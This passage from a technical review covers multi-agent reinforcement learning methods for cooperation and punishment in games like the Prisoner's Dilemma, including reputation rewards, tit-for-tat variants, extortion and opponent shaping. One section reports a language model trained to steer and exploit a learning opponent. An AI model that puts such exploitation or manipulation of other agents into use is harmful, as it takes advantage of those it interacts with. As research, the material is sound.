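Suppose β is 0.5 and reputation immediately becomes 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating with a cooperator then earns 3 and defecting earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 0.5. The agent therefore matches its partner's move. A fixed weight on the other player's payoff could not produce this behavior with these payoffs. A good reputation cannot raise the sucker's payoff within the round, since any multiple of 0 is 0, but the agent might still accept that payoff to protect its reputation for later rounds.

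Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played its four neighbours. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. With a temptation of 1.3 and a sucker's payoff of −0.3, 98% of moves were cooperative under LR2. Agents that could see reputations but trained on the unmodified game reward did not cooperate at all. The payoffs used here would be a harsher dilemma on the same scale, with a temptation of 1.5 and a sucker's payoff of −0.5.

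Every agent in that population used LR2, so the experiment did not test what happens when neighbours rate dishonestly or not at all. If an agent's reputation stays the same whatever it does, the formula multiplies all its payoffs by the same number. The agent then behaves like a selfish learner, so it is safe from defectors but will betray cooperators.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise the formula for a different reason. When cooperating with a defector brings a negative payoff, a good reputation makes the loss larger. At β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 receives the full loss, while one with a reputation of 0 receives half. Song and colleagues argue that this discourages cooperation early in training, when agents often cooperate alone. An owner worried about exploitation may welcome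 a stronger reaction to such losses.

A more serious problem appears when a single LR2 agent joins a population with fixed rules. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Reciprocity Gradient* with norms such as Stern Judging, which gives a good reputation to those who help reputable players and refuse disreputable ones. An agent has to treat the two groups differently to do well, but LR2 learned to treat everyone the same, as did three standard learning methods without a reputation reward. Lin and colleagues' own agent learned to distinguish between the groups from the game reward alone. It modelled how the other players assign and respond to reputations, used that model to trace the effects of its actions, and reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

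Song and colleagues also do without the reputation reward. Their agent, COOPER, learns from the game reward both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. They placed one COOPER agent among fixed players that defected against anyone without a good reputation. COOPER kept cooperating until its reputation was high enough for those players to cooperate too. It also cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators, but did not betray them completely because that would have damaged its reputation.

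The uncooperative players in these tests all responded to a good reputation, so none was a permanent defector. A permanent defector might be able to exploit the rules that COOPER agents developed among themselves. In one network, agents with few connections always cooperated after any outcome except mutual cooperation, after which they cooperated only some of the time. If they kept to that pattern with a permanent defector, they would cooperate with it in every round.

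## Agents that switch between cooperation and punishment

Reciprocators and imitators have to learn from their training reward when to retaliate. A designer can instead train two policies, one that cooperates and one that defects, and write the rule for switching between them by hand.

### Charging a partner for what it gained

In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich built approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) to extend tit-for-tat to games like Coins, where no single move is a defection. Before it meets a partner, the agent learns two policies in separate rounds of self-play. It learns to defect when each copy trains on its own score, and to cooperate when each copy trains on the sum of both scores.

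During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. At each step it compares the partner's move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. The difference is the partner's debit:

D = Q(s, actual move) − Q(s, cooperative move)

Here Q is the total reward the *partner* can expect if both players cooperate from the next step on. The agent estimates Q by simulating the rest of the game many times from each of the two moves. The agent adds each debit to a running balance W. Once W passes a threshold T, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, where k is long enough for the partner to lose more than α times the balance. It then resets the balance to zero and cooperates again.

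Suppose an agent and its partner are cooperating in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, and the partner defects once. The partner gets 4 instead of 3, so the debit is 1. With T = 0.5 and α = 1.5, the punishment has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than 1.5 points. One round of mutual defection is enough, because it gives the partner 1 instead of 3. Over the two rounds, the partner gets 5 instead of 6. With α = 3, the punishment would last two rounds.

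As with Pavlov, a one-round punishment deters a partner only if g is above 1/2. Longer punishments also deter partners who are less patient, down to a limit of g = 1/3. After the punishment, amTFT returns to cooperation whatever the partner did during it, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first.

Longer punishments protect an agent better against a permanent defector but make false alarms more harmful. Against a permanent defector, an agent that punishes for one round alternates between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. With two rounds of punishment it averages 0.67, still short of the 1 it could guarantee itself. But after a false alarm, both players lose 2 points per round of punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, so that a persistent defector faces longer and longer ones. The threshold T keeps small errors in the estimated debits from triggering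 punishment, but a partner that knows T can keep any gain that stays below it.

In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 each, close to the 68 each that two unconditional cooperators earned. A partner earned 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by grabbing every coin. Against a partner that grabbed every coin, amTFT earned −14, compared with −56 for an unconditional cooperator and 2 for a selfish agent. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against a frozen amTFT agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more than when the frozen agent was selfish.

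This approach depends largely on measuring defection by how much the partner gains from it. A partner that takes a different route to the same coin gains nothing, so its debit is about zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected permanently once its partner made a move that differed from the agent's own cooperative policy. Two such agents earned 2 each, no more than two selfish ones.

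### Watching only one's own score

To calculate debits, amTFT has to see the partner's moves, know its rewards and simulate the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, dropped most of these requirements. Their second agent, CCC, trains the same two policies but then watches only its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above

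T = (1 − L) × (reward when both cooperate) + L × (reward when only the agent cooperates)

and defects otherwise. L sets how lenient the agent is.

With the standard payoffs and L = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. If the partner defects once after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average payoff falls to 2.73 and the agent keeps cooperating. A second defection lowers the average to 2.5, and the agent starts defecting. The partner can make up for this by cooperating while the agent defects. Two such rounds, each worth 4 to the agent, raise the average to 2.71 and restore cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

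The agent has two proven long-run guarantees. With a cooperator, both players' average payoffs approach the payoff for mutual cooperation. A partner whose play keeps the agent's average below the threshold ends up with no more than the payoff for mutual defection. Neither guarantee covers a partner that defects in slightly under 10% of rounds. Such a partner would average almost 3.1, while the agent would average just over 2.7 and never retaliate. The agent also reacts more slowly as the game goes on. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect 111 times in a row before the agent's average fell to the threshold.

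The proofs require that the long-run average reward for any pair of policies does not depend on where the game started. In a game of limited length, the agent also has to allow for luck, so it simulates many games between two cooperators and bases its threshold on one of the poorer results instead of the average. Lowering the threshold makes the agent less likely to mistake a cooperator for a defector but more likely to miss a real defector.

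Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, a game where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so an agent that leaves a young fish gives up 1 point and can let its partner gain 3, as when an agent cooperates in the standard game. They trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward and set the threshold using the 10th percentile of cooperative games and L = 0.05. CCC kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it, although it never saw their actions.

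They also compared CCC with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The players get the best joint result by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In Risky Pong, the player who concedes has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2. The comparison uses the three measures that Lerer and Peysakhovich defined.

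| Game | Agent | Safety | Self-match | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Always cooperate | −18.4 | 0 | −12.3 |
| Pong | CCC | −4.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −5.2 | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Always cooperate | −23.6 | −0.7 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −12.2 | −0.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.1 | −3.6 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did as well as amTFT with much less computation. In Risky Pong, a partner did better by defecting against CCC than by cooperating with it. Even after an opponent has scored five times, there is a 59% chance that the agent has lost nothing, in which case its own score shows no sign of the defection. amTFT judged each move by its expected loss and avoided exploitation. But two amTFT agents earned −3.6 each, perhaps because the large random losses made their simulated debits noisy and caused false alarms.

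Luck can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a player who divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually produces an equal split and one that rarely does. If the player picks the first die and it happens to produce an unequal split, CCC treats this as defection, while an agent that judges the choice of die does not. If some hidden condition raises or lowers both players' rewards together, an agent could compare the two rewards instead of relying on its own, but it would need to observe its partner's reward.

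### Punishing a learning algorithm

Both of these agents finish training before they play. If the players are still learning when they meet, even a cooperative learner will sometimes defect, because it is exploring or has not yet found the cooperative policy. The designer then has to decide which learning algorithms the agent should punish, rather than which moves it should punish.

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game. Each owner picks an algorithm, and the owner's payoff is the average reward that the algorithm earns over the whole interaction. A *learning equilibrium* is a set of algorithms, one per owner, in which no owner can gain by switching to a different algorithm. This is a stronger requirement than learning to play an equilibrium of the underlying game, because an owner might still gain by deploying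 an agent that learns differently. Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2003.

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, constructed such an equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. While playing, each agent learns the cooperative policy, the most that each other player could gain by defecting, and how to hold a defector's payoff down. The number of punishments is

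K = (V_defect − V_cooperate) / (V_cooperate − V_punished), rounded up

With the standard payoffs, this ratio is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, so K = 1. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, retaliation eventually made selfish learning less rewarding than using the same algorithm as the opponent. However, the agents must see every move and reward and agree in advance on when to explore, since an exploratory defection would otherwise look like a real one.

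Clifton and Riché replaced this agreement with a statistical test. Their agent, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishing policy from the negative of its partner's reward. After each episode of 20 steps, it compares how well two models explain the partner's recent moves. One assumes that the partner is also learning from the summed rewards and explores at some unknown rate, while the other is flexible enough to fit whatever the partner does. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, L-TFT punishes for one episode. It announces the punishment so that another L-TFT agent does not retaliate.

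In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, L-TFT learned to cooperate with a copy of itself. It also reached cooperation with an exploiter that simulated the test and defected whenever it expected to go unnoticed. It punished a naive selfish learner but earned little while doing so.

The designer has to choose how much evidence the test requires. Clifton and Riché compared several settings over 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The exploiter in the last column assumed the lenient setting.

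| L-TFT's test | L-TFT earns against a copy | L-TFT earns against the exploiter | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| Lenient | −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The strict test probably did worse against a copy because of false alarms, but agents that tried to exploit it lost a lot of reward. Neither setting is best against every opponent. In equilibrium, the first owner uses the lenient test 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise, while the second owner deploys an exploiter 12% of the time. L-TFT can therefore still be exploited somewhat in the short run, although every pairing had reached mutual cooperation by the end of the games.

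More recent work refines both the test and the punishment. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses tests that keep the chance of ever punishing a cooperator low and still detect any significant deviation in finite time. Small deviations may go unpunished forever, like those of a partner that defects just rarely enough to satisfy CCC. More players mean more tests and more chances of a false alarm, so each test must require stronger evidence. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scales the punishment to the severity of the defection and varies the probability of punishing, so that agents don't sacrifice reward on punishments that achieve nothing.

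### Two ideas of a fair outcome

A switching agent needs a definition of cooperation, and so far that has been the highest total payoff. This is an obvious choice in a symmetric game, but less so in an asymmetric one. Suppose two players get nothing unless they pick the same option. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the player who gets less. If their owners trained them on different standards, the players may pick different options and get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

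In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested amTFT agents in a variant of Coins where full cooperation benefits one player more than the other. Some agents maximised only the total score, and others also penalised inequality. Independently trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised only the total and 0.95 when both also penalised inequality, on a scale from 0 (cooperation failed) to 1 (the best result by either standard). A mixed pair scored only 0.12, because amTFT treated some moves towards a more equal outcome as defections and punished them.

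With the roles reversed, a mixed pair scored 0.92, probably because only the disadvantaged player has a reason to take extra coins to make the outcome more equal. In that pair, the disadvantaged player aimed for the highest total instead.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built flexible agents that can follow either standard. A flexible agent first checks whether its partner is following the other standard, and if so, it may switch to that standard instead of punishing. Pairs with at least one flexible agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. But a flexible agent ends up following whichever standard a stubborn partner insists on, so owners have a reason to deploy stubborn agents. Stastny and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain point, an agent can't get better results with partners that hold other standards without becoming exploitable.

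Long simulations also made the estimated debits so variable that amTFT detected defections that had not happened. The researchers therefore calculated each debit from the immediate rewards alone, which works only if a defection affects the rewards at once.

### Putting oneself in the opponent's place

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built a switching agent that learns from its own reward alone. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA) begins with a three-part model of the opponent. An encoder condenses the history of states and moves into a running summary. A second network turns the summary into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that describes how the opponent is currently behaving. The third part predicts the opponent's move for each move the agent might make. Training penalises inaccurate predictions and sudden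 changes in the latent variable.

The agent then estimates how its move affects the opponent by swapping places with it. Let Q(a, b) be the agent's value when it plays a and the opponent plays b, and let b̂ be the predicted response to a. The cooperative and defecting Q-functions are

Q_C(a, b) = Q(a, b) + α · Q(b̂, a)

Q_D(a, b) = Q(a, b) − α · Q(b̂, a)

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if the two players swapped moves. If α = 1, only the current round counts and the prediction is right, then Q_C with a cooperator is 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting. With a defector, it is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Q_C therefore works like a weight of α on the other player's payoff, with the familiar threshold of 1/3, and favours cooperation with both opponents. Q_D favours defection with both (4 against 0 with a cooperator, and 0 against −4 with a defector).

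To decide between the two policies, the agent keeps a cumulative sum:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + δ(t))

Here δ is the value the agent expects from a cooperative opponent minus the value it gets from the opponent's actual move. Since the agent cannot see a cooperative opponent's policy, it uses its own cooperative policy instead. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation.

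The swapped term in Q_C depends on the predicted move rather than the actual one, so it cancels out of δ, leaving only the agent's own loss. In the standard game, a defection against a cooperating agent can add as much as 3 to G, whereas amTFT would record the partner's gain of 1. The designer sets K in advance, while amTFT calculates how long a punishment must be. With a threshold of 5, an opponent could defect twice and gain 2 points before the agent reacted. One round of punishment would only cancel that gain, so K would have to be at least 2. With K = 2, a permanent defector would hold the agent to an average of 0.5 points per round.

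An agent whose cooperative policy still defects in 10% of rounds expects a little less than full cooperation from its opponent. Each cooperative move by the opponent then lowers G by 0.3, and each defection raises it by 2.7. Later cooperation offsets occasional mistakes, but an opponent that spreads out its defections and defects in fewer than 10% of rounds will also rarely trigger a punishment.

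Morri and colleagues tested RQA against a selfish learner trained with PPO in four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the standard payoffs. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. CleanUp-Lite is a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can also zap each other. The table gives the two players' combined payoff. The pre-trained agent learned its policies in self-play before it met the opponent, and the other switching agent learned them while playing the opponent.

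| Game | PPO against itself | PPO against RQA that only cooperates | PPO against pre-trained switching RQA | PPO against learning switching RQA | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| CleanUp-Lite | 14 | 18 | not tested | 16 | not reported |

Without switching, RQA was easy to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it earned 0.7 a round, while PPO earned 3.7. With switching, the combined payoff was 5.99, so both players cooperated almost all the time and earned about 3 each. PPO always defected against other PPO learners, but the switching agent got it to cooperate without knowing PPO's rewards.

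In CleanUp-Lite, switching did not help. The switching agent tried to zap its opponent about twice as often as the purely cooperative agent did, and the combined payoff was slightly lower, though the differences are within the variation between the five runs. Morri and colleagues plausibly suggest that switching did not help because the players mainly need to coordinate who cleans and who harvests, and a zapped player cannot clean.

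Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent only against PPO. They did not test it against a permanent defector, a copy of itself, or an exploiter trained to stay below its threshold. L-TFT had to pass a test against that kind of exploiter.

### What each agent has to know

| Agent | Needs the other player's rewards? | Needs to see the other player's moves? | Needs both policies before play? |
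|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | yes | yes | yes |
| CCC | only in training | no | yes |
| Foolproof cooperative learning | yes | yes | no |
| L-TFT | yes | yes | no |
| RQA | no | yes | no |

If an agent relies on knowing its partner's rewards, the partner's owner has a reason to misreport them. Clifton and Riché regard the assumption that these rewards are known as perhaps the most restrictive one they make. CCC avoids the problem during play, but the designer still needs to know both players' rewards to train its cooperative policy.

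Instead of using the opponent's rewards, RQA assumes that the opponent is in a similar position, with the same moves and the same ranking of outcomes, though the reward amounts can differ. In one test, purely cooperative RQA agents learned to cooperate when one had the standard payoffs and the other got 9, 7, −2 and −4 for the same four outcomes. The assumption fails if, for example, the opponent values the agent's losses for their own sake and so prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. RQA would still count this opponent's defections as punishment, while amTFT, if it knew the opponent's true rewards, could calculate that defecting would not deter the opponent.

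## Agents that assume their opponent is learning

The agents in this section train on the game reward. Unlike naive learners, they expect the other player to adapt, so they choose actions partly to influence what that player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. A selfish agent has good reason to make its opponent cooperate but no reason to share the gains equally.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how one player can demand an unfair share. An extortioner plays a fixed strategy that ties the two average payoffs together, whatever the other player does:

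extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P)

Here χ is the extortion factor, the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection.

Suppose that in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after the opponent has cooperated, and never after it has defected. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. Each act of cooperation loses a player 1 point and brings the other 3, so the averages over a long game are

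opponent: 1 − y + 3 × 0.6y = 1 + 0.8y

extortioner: 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

The opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round. It then gets 1.8 and the extortioner gets 3.4, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's. Timing doesn't help the opponent, because only its overall rate of cooperation matters. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives it no advantage.

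If the extortioner cooperates with probability p instead of 0.6, an opponent that always cooperates gets 3p − 1 points more than under mutual defection, and the extortioner gets 3 − p more. At p = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat and the gains are equal. As p falls towards 1/3, the same threshold as before, the extortioner's payoff rises towards 3.67, but the opponent's gain from cooperating falls to zero. The opponent must also be fairly patient. At p = 0.6, a point given up now brings back 1.8 points a round later, so cooperating is worthwhile only if g is above 5/9.

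Press and Dyson simulated a game with a temptation payoff of 5, in which opponents improved their own payoff in small steps. All of them ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner. An opponent that expects the extortioner to respond can instead refuse to cooperate, hurting both players in the hope of getting better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is futile if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

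A fixed extortioner is safe from defectors, but it does badly against a copy of itself. If each cooperates at 0.6 times the other's rate, cooperation falls to zero and both get a payoff of 1.

### Looking one learning step ahead

To extort in this way, a designer has to know the payoffs and calculate the probabilities in advance. Foerster and colleagues wanted agents to learn how to influence each other instead. Their LOLA method was the first to shape an opponent by calculating how the agent's own policy affects the opponent's next learning step.

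A naive learner raises its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the two players' present parameters, while a LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected reward after the opponent has taken one naive learning step Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂. To a first approximation, this adds one term to the naive rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first factor in the new term measures how much the agent gains when the opponent's policy changes. The second measures how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns.

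In a simplified version of the standard game, this term leads to reciprocity. The agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and q after the opponent defects, while the opponent has a single probability y of cooperating. If all three are 0.5, the naive rule pushes p and q down with a strength of 0.5 each, because cooperating loses points. But a higher p makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent, and a higher q makes it less so. The new term adds 9η to the push on p and subtracts 9η from the push on q. With η = 0.1, the agent raises p with a strength of 0.4 and lowers q with a strength of 1.4, moving it towards tit-for-tat.

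The same rule can lead to extortion. Once the opponent always cooperates and q has reached 0, the naive term pushes p down with a strength of 1 and the shaping term pushes it up with a strength of 3η(3 − p). At η = 0.14, the two terms balance at about p = 0.6, which is the extortionate strategy from the earlier example.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The table gives average payoffs for agents with exact derivatives. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent.

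| Pairing | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Both players did better when one of two naive learners switched to LOLA, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat and came close to full cooperation. Modelling the opponent as a LOLA agent brought no further benefit, so the results showed no sign of an arms race. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a round-robin tournament against several older learning algorithms.

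The basic version of LOLA uses the opponent's exact parameters and assumes that the opponent learns by naive gradient steps of a known size. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for exact parameters by estimating them from the opponent's moves. With estimated parameters, the share of coins collected in Coins that matched the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to 60%. This version still assumes a naive learner, which is false when the opponent is another LOLA agent or never learns. In the simplified example, the agent would keep cooperating 60% of the time with a fixed cooperator to encourage learning, even though the cooperator's policy never changes.

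### Opponents that take many learning steps

Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than a gradient method does. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) argue that it could, because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead is unprepared for an opponent that keeps optimising. They tested POLA, an improved form of LOLA for neural networks, in a small version of Coins. Their opponent approximated a best response using tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. By sometimes defecting, this opponent earned more against POLA than it would have by always cooperating.

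Best Response Shaping (BRS) replaces the opponent's predicted learning step with an approximate best response. During training, the agent plays against a network called the detective, which has learned to respond well to many policies. The detective chooses its move by simulating how the agent would behave from the current position. The agent can then calculate how changing its own policy would change the detective's choices, and it learns a policy that makes cooperation the detective's best response.

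BRS was a better partner than POLA for a copy of itself and for the tree-search opponent, which cooperated fully with the finished BRS agent. Two BRS agents playing each other earned 0.33 each, almost the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earned, while two POLA agents earned 0.23. POLA defended better against a permanent defector, earning −0.03 to BRS's −0.11. An unconditional cooperator earned −0.31 against the same opponent.

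The cooperation also depended on including self-play in the BRS agents' training. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that self-play is equivalent to sharing rewards in a symmetric game. Without it, the agents learned policies that resembled extortion and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defected first and then copied the opponent's moves. Preparing a selfish agent for a best-responding opponent therefore taught it to exploit that opponent, and preventing this required something close to a prosocial reward.

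### When both players try to shape each other

Two agents that shape each other's learning can end up worse off than two naive learners. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents that could predict both each other's moves and each other's learning. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents reliably learned to cooperate. Chicken was much harder, because each player wants to go straight while the other swerves. An agent that knew its opponent was learning could use this to make the opponent swerve, but when both agents tried it, sometimes neither swerved, which is the worst outcome.

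The tandem game is a simpler example of how this can happen. Players choose numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each is rewarded for a large number of its own and penalized for a large sum. Two naive learners settle on a sum of 1 and a combined payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents each raise their own number, expecting the other to lower its number. With a look-ahead step of 0.1, the sum rises to about 1.31 and the combined payoff falls to about −0.82.

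Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a modified form of LOLA, weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with the rest of the update. Two SOS agents avoid the loss in the tandem game, but a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. Hutter points out that the agents' owners then face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by deploying LOLA whatever the other deploys, although both would prefer that everyone used SOS.

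### Steering a language model

Model-free opponent shaping (MFOS) makes no assumption about the opponent's learning rule. It treats the opponent's training as one long game. An inner agent plays each episode, the opponent learns between episodes, and an outer agent adjusts the inner agent's policy to maximise the total reward over all episodes. A later method, SHAPER, combines the two agents in a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

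Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this idea to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, replaces the network's memory with text in the shaper's prompt, which contains the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it trained with PPO. The opponent was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how its play had changed the opponent. After training, each pair played 100 games.

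The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 point if the moves match and the other wins it if they differ.

| Game | Two naive learners earn | Shaper earns | Its opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
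| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned more than 3.67, the most an extortioner can earn. Judging by the scores, the opponent cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3%. This counts as exploitation by all three standards, since the opponent could have guaranteed itself a score of 1.

An extortioner gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, but by the end of training the shaper gave almost none. It cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, then reduced it further. It probably exploited how slowly the opponent unlearned cooperation. If so, an opponent that kept learning should eventually defect, and scores measured after training would overstate what a shaper can earn indefinitely.

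The shaper earned at least 3.95 whether the opponent initially cooperated with a probability of about 75%, 50% or 25%, which Garcia Segura and colleagues varied by choosing different action words. The extra information in the prompt did not explain the result, because a naive learner that saw counts of the outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection.

The fourth row of the table shows the result when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's training reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's rewards unchanged. The shaper led the opponent to cooperate, and both earned close to 3 under the original payoffs. In a single round, this reward favours cooperating with a cooperator (6 versus 4) and defecting against a defector (1 versus 0). Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect, but no fixed weight on the other player's payoff would. When the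 researchers instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of the payoffs, it cooperated while its opponent defected.

In the Stag Hunt, the shaper guided its opponent to the better outcome every time without needing a bonus, whereas nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on the poorer one. Shaping helped both players when their interests mostly agreed, but only the shaper when they conflicted. The experiments used one small model that replied with a single word, so they don't show whether larger models are harder to steer or whether negotiating in words would change the outcome.

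### Cooperation from a mixed pool

All of these methods give the agent special mechanisms for influencing a learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can be enough if the agent meets sufficiently varied opponents.

They built on 2025 work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues on learning-aware policy gradients, which account for several of the opponent's learning steps when updating an agent. Meulemans and colleagues had explained why such agents come to cooperate. A learning-aware agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. The population therefore has to contain both kinds of agent, because learning-aware agents learn to extort by playing naive learners and then learn to cooperate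 by playing each other.

Weis and colleagues removed the division between the two kinds. Their agents were small recurrent networks that saw the entire history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. Each agent played another learning agent in half of the episodes and a fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

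The researchers trained agents with either A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, or their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). In PPI, a single network learns to predict the agent's moves, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of moves with higher predicted rewards. The network then trains on the new games and all earlier ones, so the improved behaviour becomes its new starting point.

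With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during an episode and move towards a best response. This is in-context learning, since the agent's behaviour changes with the history it has seen while its parameters stay the same.
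2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent adapted towards cooperation and received the smaller share. The extortioner earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation would have given each player 1.
3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within an episode, and training then reinforced the change.

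The extortioners in the third stage can escape the mutual defection that two fixed extortioners end in, because they can adapt. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, suppose two players each cooperate with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates and 0 after the other defects, so both end up with 1. If one of them starts to cooperate with probability 0.2 after a defection, its average payoff rises to about 1.21, because the other reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The more forgiving player's two probabilities still differ by 0.4, which is above the 1/3 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, so the partner also gains by cooperating more.

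Mixed training runs all these stages at once. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode, and cooperation rose as the episode went on. Each agent acts as a naive learner within an episode, but as an extortioner across episodes because its parameters change in response to how other agents adapt.

Two other experiments removed the need to adapt. In one, each agent received its opponent's exact strategy at the start of the episode, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. In the other, the researchers removed the opponents with fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. Both experiments led to mutual defection. An agent that knows it faces a learner can keep a separate policy for that case, without the adaptation that made it open to influence. Baker's agents also stopped reciprocating when both players had the same information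 about their rewards, so cooperation depended on uncertainty about the other player in Baker's design as well as this one.

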